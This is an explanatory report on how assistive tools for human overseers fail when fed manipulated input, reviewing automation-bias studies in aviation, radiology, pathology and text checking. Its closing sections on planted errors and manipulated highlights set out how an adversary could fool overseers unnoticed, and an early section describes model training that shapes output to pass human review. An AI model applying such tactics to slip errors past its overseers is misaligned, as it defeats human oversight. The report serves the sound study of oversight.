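# How human overseers perform when their assistive tools are fed manipulated input

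## What assistive tools do for overseers and how their failure is measured

Human oversight means having a person check the output of an AI system, a machine or a colleague, and step in when something is wrong. An overseer is anyone who must approve, reject, grade or correct that output, such as a radiologist signing off an AI-drafted scan report or a programmer reviewing generated code. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into monitoring and intervening, and includes spotting malicious manipulation among its duties.

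Overseers increasingly use assistive tools, which are software that helps them judge. A tool may underline a doubtful passage, propose a diagnosis or argue for one answer over another. Most of the time it helps, but judging gets harder when the tool is wrong, and harder still when manipulated input caused the error. Manipulated input is material that someone has changed or chosen, or that training has shaped, so that the tool, the overseer or both misjudge it.

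When someone proofreads a letter with a spell-checker, the letter is the item under review, the proofreader is the overseer, and the spell-checker is the tool. Government Technology reported a small study in which 33 undergraduates proofread a one-page business letter, half of them with Microsoft Word's underlining and half without. Students with high verbal test scores made 5 errors on average without the software and 16 with it, while students with lower scores went from 12.3 to 17. The better proofreaders had more to lose by relying on imperfect software. The averages are rough because 33 people were split into four groups, but it is striking that errors rose at both skill levels even though nobody had tampered with the tool.

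### Kinds of tool, and where manipulation gets in

Assistive tools differ in how much of the judging they do. A highlighter marks the passages or image regions that deserve attention and leaves the verdict to the overseer. A recommendation system gives a verdict ("abnormal", "reject"), often with a probability. An explanation gives reasons for a verdict, for instance the features of a case that weighed most in a prediction. A critic lists flaws in a piece of work. An adviser answers the overseer's questions or argues for a conclusion. Many products combine these functions. The software in Gaube and colleagues' running example, which looks for bleeding in head scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage.

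Manipulation can enter this arrangement at four places. Someone can alter the item, here the scan, so that the software, the radiologist or both misread it. Someone can tamper with the tool by corrupting its training data or the instructions it runs under. Someone can interfere with the display, so that the screen shows a different answer from the one the software computed or highlights the wrong region. Finally, if an AI model produced the item, that model's training can shape the item to pass review. This can happen without an attacker, because if developers reward a model whenever a human rater approves its answer, training also reinforces errors that raters tend to miss.

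Where the manipulation enters determines what the overseer can still check. A radiologist shown a false display can find the evidence to overrule it by looking at the original scan, but if the scan itself was altered, nothing at hand will show that the tool is wrong.

Many of a tool's wrong answers come from accidental faults, which can be random or systematic. Random faults follow no pattern. Systematic faults recur under some condition, as when software that learned from adult scans does badly on children's, and an overseer who gets feedback may learn to watch for them. An adversary, unlike an accidental fault, can choose the cases where an error benefits them, keep the tool accurate everywhere else so that trust stays high, and switch to a new pattern once people discover the old one. These can all look alike to the overseer. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions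 in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) lists technical errors, data drift, faulty inputs and cyberattacks as possible causes of the same symptom, an inaccurate output.

A second checker adds protection only to the extent that the two checkers make errors on different cases. Suppose a person is right on 80% of cases and a tool on 95%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases (0.20 × 0.05). If the person also gets wrong every case the tool gets wrong, they have shared errors on 5% of cases, and neither can correct the other on those. "Form" typed for "from" is a mild example, because a simple spell-checker accepts it and readers tend to miss it too. Anyone who wants a bad item to pass will look for shared errors. Adding another tool may not help much either. Separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to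 process information in similar ways, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI written with guidance from over 100 experts.

### Graceful and catastrophic failure

Two measurements are needed to judge how much damage a tool's failure did. Unaided accuracy is the share of cases a person gets right without the tool. Aided accuracy is the share the person gets right with it, calculated separately for cases where the tool is right and where it is wrong.

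A tool fails gracefully if, when it goes wrong, aided accuracy stays close to unaided accuracy, or the overseer notices and stops relying on it. It fails catastrophically if aided accuracy falls far below unaided accuracy and the overseer does not notice. Schlicker and colleagues accept this comparison with the unaided person as one criterion of successful oversight, alongside the alternative that person and tool together should beat the tool alone. "Close" and "far" have no fixed cut-off, but on a question with two possible answers, aided accuracy under 50% means the overseer would have done better by guessing at random.

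A simple model shows what drives the result. Suppose a person adopts the tool's answer with probability *r* and otherwise gives their own. With *U* for unaided accuracy and *a* for the tool's accuracy,

aided accuracy = (1 − *r*)*U* + *r*·*a*

If *U* = 0.80 and *r* = 0.5, a good tool with *a* = 0.95 raises accuracy to 0.40 + 0.475 = 0.875. A fully manipulated tool, with *a* = 0, lowers it to 0.40. If an adversary manipulates a share *m* of the cases, accuracy becomes 0.875 − 0.475*m*, which falls back to 0.80 when *m* is about 0.16. Above that share, the overseer would be more accurate without the tool.

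The 16% break-even point does not depend on *r*. The tool changes the overseer's accuracy by *r*(*a* − *U*), so it helps exactly when it is more accurate than the person, and *r* only scales the gain or loss. A cautious overseer with *r* = 0.2 has an accuracy of 0.83 with the clean tool and 0.64 with the fully manipulated one.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance, consistent with this *r*, as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the one they would have made. When the two recommendations agree, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the tool.

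The model is pessimistic in assuming that people give up their right answers as readily as their wrong ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses a more optimistic assumption in its model for testing job candidates, that people who can do the task do it and people who cannot submit the AI's answer. With the figures above, that gives 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.99 with the clean tool and 0.80 with the fully manipulated one. Such an overseer gains more from the clean tool than the first and loses nothing with the manipulated one, but has to know when they are stuck.

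### What an average hides

In practice *r* is not one number. People may adopt right advice more often than wrong advice, or, if someone has made the wrong advice persuasive, less often. Write *p* for the adoption rate when the tool is right and *q* for the rate when it is wrong. Aided accuracy is then (1 − *p*)*U* + *p* where the tool is right and (1 − *q*)*U* where it is wrong. Keep *U* at 0.80 and *p* at 0.5, let the tool be wrong on 5% of cases, and vary *q*:

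| Adoption of wrong advice (*q*) | Accuracy where the tool is right | Accuracy where the tool is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.891 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.859 |

All three averages are above the unaided 0.80 and about three points apart. But when the tool is wrong, the overseer in the top row still does well, while the one in the bottom row gets almost every case wrong. Guo and colleagues distinguish discrimination loss, which comes from following the tool in the wrong cases, from the loss that comes from following it too often or too seldom overall. A manipulator can cause discrimination loss without changing how often the overseer relies on the tool overall.

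Manipulation does more harm when it targets high-stakes cases. If 20 of 1,000 invoices are fraudulent and a fraudster makes the tool give the wrong answer on exactly those 20, an overseer with *r* = 0.5 on every invoice misses 12 of the frauds, while an unaided overseer would miss 4. Overall accuracy still rises, from 80% to almost 87%, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would keep the tool. But if one missed fraud costs as much as 100 ordinary errors, the total loss more than doubles, from the equivalent of about 600 ordinary errors to about 1,320.

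Some researchers do look only at the aggregate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a line of work that skips overreliance as such and asks whether people with AI do better on the whole than people alone. Finding the damage takes finer records. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a scheme for cases where person and tool disagree. A person who starts out right against a wrong tool can hold firm, which counts as correct self-reliance, or switch, which counts as over-reliance. A person who starts out wrong against a right tool can switch, to their benefit, or wrongly hold firm. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that clinics log the same things: the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, with attention to changes from correct to incorrect. (Making people commit to an answer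 before they see the tool's may also change how they behave, which is the idea behind cognitive forcing.)

Definitions of over-reliance differ on whether to count errors the person would have made anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) includes them, defining over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, whatever the person thought beforehand. This report uses the same definition from here on. The narrower definition excludes those errors and so comes closer to measuring the harm the tool itself did. Either measure must be paired with a measure of false alarms, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every manipulated item but is useless. Peh and colleagues therefore treat checking as a detection task and measure both the errors people catch and the correct statements they needlessly change.

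### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists studied it in cockpits well before chatbots became a concern. It causes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong prompt even though other evidence contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in a simulated flight (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). Eighty students used a joystick to stay on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right. Across 100 events,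 the aid failed to announce six and gave a false directive on another six.

According to Skitka's *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives (65%), even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted the aid. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

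Over all 100 events, however, the aided group did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided group. These totals can be broken down by subtraction. Aided students got 83.0 right on the 88 events where the aid worked, compared with 71.9 for unaided students, but only 5.6 right on the 12 where it failed, compared with 11.8. If people had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped improving the overall score once it failed on about a fifth of events, close to the 16% in the worked example.

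These students underestimated how reliably the aid announced events, guessing about 81% on average when the true figure was 94%. Their general distrust did not help them identify which announcements they should doubt.

Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but professional pilots did no better in a related simulation. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. It would help to know whether they failed to check the other indicators or checked and discounted them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people do not consult contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the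 machine anyway. Counting button presses cannot distinguish the two forms, and requiring people to check the evidence can correct only the weak form.

Skitka's follow-up with 144 students suggests that simple reminders do little. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive made a difference to omission or commission errors. An explicit lesson on both kinds of error reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

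Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including medical diagnostics, though its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. They also cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. If that holds up more widely, *U* itself falls as overseers use the tool, and even a graceful failure returns them to a lower level than before. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found some studies that report automation bias and others with little or no sign of it, including a direct disagreement over whether domain experts show it.

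*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. In it, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Workers were shown each figure as an AI's, but the researchers had prepared the figures and planted errors in some. Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, which made them reject fewer figures and miss more errors. Their overall accuracy was still slightly higher, 68% against 66%, because they also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones, but the difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers controlled for who the workers were and how long they took.

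Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, and a bonus for accuracy made no difference. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. This seems at odds with research cited by Bengio and colleagues, which found that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. It also suggests that a run of blatant mistakes may not put overseers on guard.

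The kind of error did matter. Workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. This last kind looks like a good candidate for shared error. But every worker saw an AI suggestion, and without an unaided group for comparison, it is unclear how much of the low catch rate comes from the influence of the AI's answer and how much from the difficulty of the rules.

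## Physicians using a diagnostic tool that gets steadily worse

A tool that screens for heart disease might work well for months and then start missing murmurs. Schlicker and colleagues compressed that decline into one session to test whether physicians would notice it and override the tool. Of the 48 participants, whom the researchers call physicians, 11 were experienced doctors, 19 were residents and 18 were still final-year medical students.

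Each participant put on headphones and classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The screen showed plots of the sound wave and its frequencies, and participants could replay a recording as often as they liked. They read that the tool had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with plots from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

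Half the participants saw the tool's answer before they listened. The other half listened, committed to an answer, and could revise it after seeing the tool's. This second procedure, called cognitive forcing, also let the researchers measure unaided accuracy.

Physicians' accuracy with the tool fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Their accuracy without it did not decline significantly, so tiredness and harder recordings are unlikely to explain the drop.

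The tool was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so a score of 58% means that physicians contradicted the tool on 58% of the recordings and accepted its wrong answer on the other 42%. The simple model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much they relied on it. In the last block *a* = 0, so (1 − *r*)*U* = 0.583. In the first block *a* = 0.9, so (1 − *r*)*U* + 0.9*r* = 0.814. Together these give *r* of about 0.26 and *U* of about 0.78. If that is right, physicians deferred to the tool about a quarter of the time and would have scored about 20 percentage points higher in the last block by ignoring it. The estimate pools both groups and assumes that nobody changed how much they relied on the tool along the way.

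Physicians did not meet both of the standards that Schlicker and colleagues propose for successful oversight in any block. In the first block, they scored 81% with the tool, which would have scored 90% by itself. From the second block on, they beat the tool but did worse than they would have done alone. Beating the tool is a weak standard when the tool is failing, because a single correct answer is enough to beat a tool that is always wrong. When manipulation is the concern, it matters more whether overseers stay at their unaided level.

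### Why so few people noticed

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the tool had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported the decline.

If physicians were right on 78% of recordings by themselves, and their mistakes were independent of the tool's, the tool would have contradicted them on about 28% of recordings in the first block and 78% in the last. That increase was large enough to notice, but a contradiction does not show who is wrong, and the procedure had no step that revealed the correct answer.

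Participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the tool. Among those who answered before seeing the tool's recommendation, confidence in that first answer was significantly lower by the third block, even though the answers were no less accurate. Trust in the tool was significantly lower only in the fourth block, when the tool gave ten wrong recommendations in a row, and it still averaged 3.03 on a five-point scale, down from 3.40. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves first.

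Answering before seeing the tool's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who answered first scored 52%, about chance, while those who saw the tool's answer first scored 65%. Because the tool was always wrong, its answer differed from the answer-first group's whenever they were right and matched theirs whenever they were wrong. If their unaided accuracy was 78%, they gave up about a third of the correct answers they had already entered.

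It is less clear that answering first did harm. The gap was little more than one recording in ten per person, and scores varied widely within each group of 24. A simple test on the published averages for that block gives a *p*-value of about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. However, the two groups did differ significantly in how their scores changed over the four blocks.

Seeing the outcome of each decision did not stop physicians from being misled by an AI system's false labels. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to decide whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive, but 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. Physicians learned each outcome immediately,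 yet they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct answer for both groups was 50.

The physicians' own treatment decisions helped make the AI's labels look right. They treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others, so they would have seen about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with 48% of the others. The drug worked equally well in both groups, but a physician who compared recovery rates without accounting for who got the drug would have found support for the labels. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and physicians also failed to realise that.

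Individual clinicians may also struggle to notice a fault, however attentive they are. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a sepsis-warning model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see such alerts one patient at a time, so they learn little about the error rate across a hospital.

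The heart-sound experiment has several limits. Every participant met the four blocks in the same order, so order itself may have played a part. The tool went from 90% to zero within 40 recordings, whereas a real fault might be slight or come and go, and would presumably be harder to spot. The mismatch between sound and picture coincided with the tool's worst block, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the result there. (The mismatch was already on screen when people gave their first answers, and those answers held up, so it did not simply confuse them.)

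### Wrong suggestions on breast and brain scans

A diagnostic tool can mislead physicians even when most of its suggestions are correct. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each one, the screen showed a category that had supposedly come from an AI system. The suggestions were correct on the first ten mammograms and wrong on 12 of the remaining 40.

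Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. The very experienced group had only five members, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

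These figures compare mammograms where the tool's suggestion was wrong with those where it was correct. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested radiologists without the tool, the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported. The drop may therefore overstate the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised accuracy on the other mammograms. Still, the inexperienced radiologists would have to score close to 20% unaided for the wrong suggestions to have done little harm, which seems unlikely. Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

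*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) did measure unaided performance, but on a different task. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans, once with a commercial AI tool and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers included ten scans on which the tool had raised a false alarm, and they first showed the radiologists five sample cases where it had been right.

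The three least experienced readers rated 63% of the falsely flagged spots as certainly free of an aneurysm when they worked alone, but 23% when they saw the tool's marks. Their final verdicts worsened less, with the share of aneurysm-free patients they correctly cleared across the whole set falling from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be due to chance. The share of falsely flagged spots rated "certainly free" fell from 60% to 47% among the moderately experienced readers, which could also be due to chance, and stayed at 63% among the three most experienced.

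The least experienced readers also gained the most from the tool, finding 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a flagged finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

A tool can also worsen physicians' performance by flagging nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each examined 60 cases. On the cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

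### A working tool with ordinary errors

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found what looks like a much smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years in the field, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI model's estimates. The researchers trained the model on one collection of breast-cancer images and also used it on images from two others. It was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially off on the rest, though nobody had rigged it.

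An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the threshold for a method of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided judgments (7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to agree with the model when it was wrong. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to agree with the model when it was right. These switches were therefore wrong slightly more often than right. The experts' average error still fell, from about 14 percentage points alone to about 12 with the model.

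Some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. People who estimate the same image twice do not always give the same number, and no comparison group repeated the task without the model.

### Why the effects differ in size

The 7% and the mammography figures differ partly because they have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues counted reversals as a share of all aided judgments, including those where the model was right, whereas the low mammography scores cover only the 12 mammograms (30%) where the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists' scores dropped by 60 percentage points on those mammograms, which is equivalent to about 18% of all their judgments. For the very experienced radiologists, the figure is about 11%. These conversions assume that the radiologists would otherwise have done as well on those 12 mammograms as on the rest, but they suggest that the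 studies' results are closer than they look.

How participants came to trust the tool may explain some of the remaining differences between these studies. Participants in the heart-sound study read that the tool was 96% accurate and then saw it do well, and the mammography readers began with ten correct suggestions in a row. The pathologists had a short training session with three images and then worked with a model that was often visibly imperfect. But none of these experiments varied the introduction, and in Beck and colleagues' study of greenhouse-gas figures, whether the first few answers were right or wrong made no difference. People also defer to human experts. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice impaired physicians to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

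The type of task also matters. A physician has to accept or reject a verdict of "abnormal", but can compromise on a percentage, as the pathologists did. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The AI's weight fell to 0.30 when its estimate was further from the truth than their earlier one. They could apparently tell that some advice was poor, but they could not disregard it completely.

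The form of the advice may have a similar influence. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, breast-imaging residents received deliberately wrong estimates of cancer risk from a language model. Their correct BI-RADS ratings fell only from 73% to 62%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A risk estimate leaves the resident to choose the category, which may have limited the drop. But correct decisions about patient management fell from 84% to 67%.

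Experience usually made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Early-stage residents did worse with the wrong risk estimates, while advanced residents did not, and more experienced pathologists relied less on the model. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports an index of automation bias in diagnosing ear infections, where a value above 1 means the tool led clinicians towards wrong diagnoses. The index fell with experience, from 1.4 for medical students to 0.9 for clinicians who had worked for at least 11 years.

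Schlicker and colleagues found no such effect for years of experience or for self-rated skill at listening to hearts. Their sample included few experienced doctors, and only 11% of participants worked in cardiology, so a long career may not have meant much practice at hearing murmurs. The readers who withstood the false aneurysm alarms, by contrast, specialized in that kind of scan. Rosbach and colleagues point out that specialists who rely less on a tool may also ignore it when it is right.

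The pathologists erred along with the model 19 times with a ten-second limit per image and 19 times without one. But their wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit, compared with 19 without it. A time limit cannot explain the heart-sound results, since those participants could listen for as long as they wanted.

The table places the main results on the scale from graceful to catastrophic. Each placement is based on accuracy alone, except for the heart sounds, where it also reflects how few people noticed.

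| Situation | Right without the tool | Right when the tool was wrong | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, last block | About 78% (estimated) | 58% | Near catastrophic |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | Not measured | 20% | Probably catastrophic |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | Not measured | 46% | Uncertain, probably well short of graceful |
| False aneurysm alarms, inexperienced readers | 63% certain and right | 23% certain and right | Between the two |
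| False aneurysm alarms, very experienced readers | 63% certain and right | 63% certain and right | Graceful |
| Cancers the tool missed | 71% | 39% | Near catastrophic |
| Tumour-cell estimates | Not comparable | 7% of all judgments reversed | Probably nearer graceful |

### What planted errors show about an adversary

In the heart-sound and mammography experiments, the researchers planted errors in the tool's output but left the heart sounds and mammograms unaltered. Participants had the evidence they needed to overrule the tool, and many followed it anyway. That finding should carry over to an adversary who can change what a diagnostic tool shows but not the underlying sound or image.

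These experiments may understate the danger of manipulated input because the researchers did not choose their errors as an adversary would. Schlicker and colleagues kept the recordings similarly difficult across blocks and finished with a tool that was always wrong, which gave people ample opportunity to notice. An attacker would do better to copy the mammography design, which began with a clean run and introduced errors only later. Only six of 48 people remarked unprompted on the tool's fall in accuracy from 90% to zero, so a tool that is wrong on one chosen case in a hundred would probably go unnoticed.

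They may overstate it in others. A real attacker might not control a tool's output so precisely. Hospitals have second readers and further tests, and physicians may take more care with a patient than with a recording. The pathology and aneurysm tools made their own mistakes, so those studies are evidence about ordinary faults, even though the researchers picked aneurysm scans on which the tool had raised false alarms. None of the experiments included an opponent who could watch how physicians reacted and change tactics.

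## Reviewers reading text with good and bad highlights

A highlighting tool, unlike a diagnostic tool, leaves the decision to the reader. Someone sorting medical papers by whether they involve older people might see "aged 65 and over" in yellow, but still has to answer yes or no. Bad highlights can lead to a wrong answer by drawing the reader to a misleading sentence, or by leaving the decisive sentence unmarked when the reader is only skimming.

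The main benefit of highlights is speed. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the details were wrong. People who saw only the three most relevant paragraphs were faster than people who had the whole article, and about as accurate. Written explanations also saved time but made people miss more errors. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) reports that, in a pilot with three reviewers, highlights with short written reasons cut the time per article from 20 minutes to under one minute. At that speed, the reviewers can hardly have read much beyond what the software showed them.

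### Useful, useless and mixed highlights

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, tested what happens as highlights get worse. They recruited 1,337 online workers for three tasks. In two of them, workers read abstracts of scientific papers. One task was to decide whether the study involved older adults, and the other was to decide whether it involved technology for online social interaction. In the third task, workers decided whether an Amazon review was about a book.

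Earlier workers had made the highlights by marking the passages they based their answers on. Two researchers rated each highlight as good, suboptimal, neutral (no help in deciding) or bad (likely to mislead), and counted good and suboptimal ones as useful. Each new worker then saw one of six versions of a task. In four versions, 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents had useful highlights. The fifth combined all the earlier workers' highlights on each document, and the sixth had no highlights. Workers were told that the highlights might help.

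Useful highlights on every document did not significantly improve workers' accuracy in any task compared with no highlights. Median accuracy was the same with and without highlights on the technology task (67%) and the book task (94%). On the older-adults task, it was 78% with highlights and 67% without, but that difference could be due to chance.

Accuracy was significantly lower than with no highlights in only one version, the book task with useful highlights on 33% of the reviews. Accuracy in that version was also significantly lower than in the version where every highlight was useless.

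Good highlights cut the median decision time on the book task from 15.6 seconds to 9.5. A follow-up on the technology task gave workers longer pages or longer sessions, with useful highlights in 83% of the documents. Decisions were 44% faster with the longer pages and 34% faster with the longer sessions, and median accuracy stayed at 67%.

Workers whose highlights were all useless decided faster than those who had useful highlights on 33% of documents. On the technology task, they took 18.5 seconds, compared with 32.5 for workers without highlights. To explain the decision times, Ramírez and colleagues suggest that these workers learned to dismiss the highlights and look elsewhere in the text. This would also fit the accuracy results on the book task. It does not fully explain why these workers were faster than people who had no highlights, unless knowing where not to look saved time.

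The physicians in the heart-sound experiment kept accepting wrong answers even when the tool was always wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that a useless highlight is easier to recognise than a wrong verdict. If the question is about age and the software has highlighted a sentence about statistical methods, the reader can see that the highlight doesn't help, but a wrong verdict of "abnormal" looks the same as a right one.

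### What the scores for bad highlights show

For the technology task, Ramírez and colleagues also broke the results down by the quality of the highlights on each document. They used a score called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of papers marked relevant that really are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant papers that the reader finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

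A perfect reader has an F1 of 1. A reader who marks ten papers as relevant, is right about eight of them and misses eight other relevant papers has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.62.

| Documents with useful highlights | F1 with bad highlights | F1 with neutral highlights | F1 with suboptimal highlights | F1 with good highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.333 | 0.700 | – | – |
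| 33% | 0.178 | 0.685 | 0.589 | 0.731 |
| 66% | 0.551 | 0.681 | 0.556 | 0.725 |
| 100% | – | – | 0.710 | 0.744 |

Workers without highlights scored 0.717. Good highlights barely improved on that and neutral ones did little harm, but workers scored far lower on documents with bad highlights. Their scores on those documents were lowest (0.178) when a third of the documents had useful highlights, and higher (0.333) when none did. One would expect this if some useful highlights kept workers looking at the bad ones.

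There are two reasons to be careful with these figures, however. First, the groups contain different documents, and an abstract that led an earlier worker to mark a misleading passage may be confusing even without highlights. Second, F1 depends on how many relevant papers a group contains. If a reader judges 20 papers, wrongly marks four as relevant and misses one that is, accuracy is 75% however many are relevant, but F1 is 0.78 if ten are relevant and 0.29 if only two are.

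The score of 0.551 in the 66% version also fits the theory poorly. If workers trust highlights more when more of them are useful, bad highlights should have done the most harm in that version. The book task is better evidence that partly reliable highlights can mislead more than useless ones, because its comparison covers all the documents in each version.

Suppose an attacker manipulates the highlights on a share *m* of documents, and a reader relies on each highlight with probability 1 − *m*, the tool's actual reliability. The reader is then misled on a share *m*(1 − *m*) of all documents. That is 25% when half the highlights are manipulated and zero when all of them are. When 1% are manipulated, the reader is misled on only about 1% of all documents, but on 99% of the manipulated ones. An attacker who needs a few particular documents to pass would therefore do best to manipulate only those.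 Real readers won't adjust their reliance this exactly, and the scores in the table do not follow the formula.

A tool can also be only partly reliable even when no one is attacking it. In another experiment with 1,035 workers, Ramírez and colleagues tested three highlighting programs, which produced useful highlights on between 18% and 62% of documents, depending on the program and the task. On all three tasks, workers' F1 was lower with each program than without highlights. One program, built to find answers to questions, marked a passage even when the paper contained nothing on the subject.

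Merging highlights from several earlier workers seemed to help a little, giving an F1 of 0.727 on the technology task. Useful highlights outnumbered useless ones, so the merged version could drop many of the rare mistakes. To get a bad highlight into the merged version, an attacker would have to corrupt several sources or find a passage that misleads them all.

### Highlights in answers from language models

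Overseers now often use highlights to check AI-written text. In an early example, *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gave people highlights to help them check machine-written news summaries. Average time fell from 225 seconds to 178. The checkers also agreed with one another more often, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were more accurate, since people who follow the same wrong highlight also agree.

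*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy as well as speed. In HoT, or "highlighted chain of thought", a language model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses those facts. The screen shows each matching pair in the same colour, so a reader can trace a step in the answer back to the question.

The researchers collected 120 such answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, half of them right and half wrong. They randomly assigned 63 students to see answers with or without the highlights. Each student judged ten answers and had up to two minutes for each.

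| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights were about 25% faster, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without them. They also accepted more of the right answers, so part of the difference was that they accepted answers more readily overall. But the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was also smaller, at 39 percentage points compared with 51 for students without highlights. This result falls between graceful and catastrophic failure.

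One wrong answer that fooled students shows how this can happen. The question was how many field goals a football player had kicked in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted two, missed a third that came a few sentences later in the passage, and answered "two". A student who checked only the highlighted text would have found no error. In another case, the model highlighted the right numbers but multiplied them incorrectly. Highlights can show which facts an answer uses, but they can't reveal errors in reasoning like this one.

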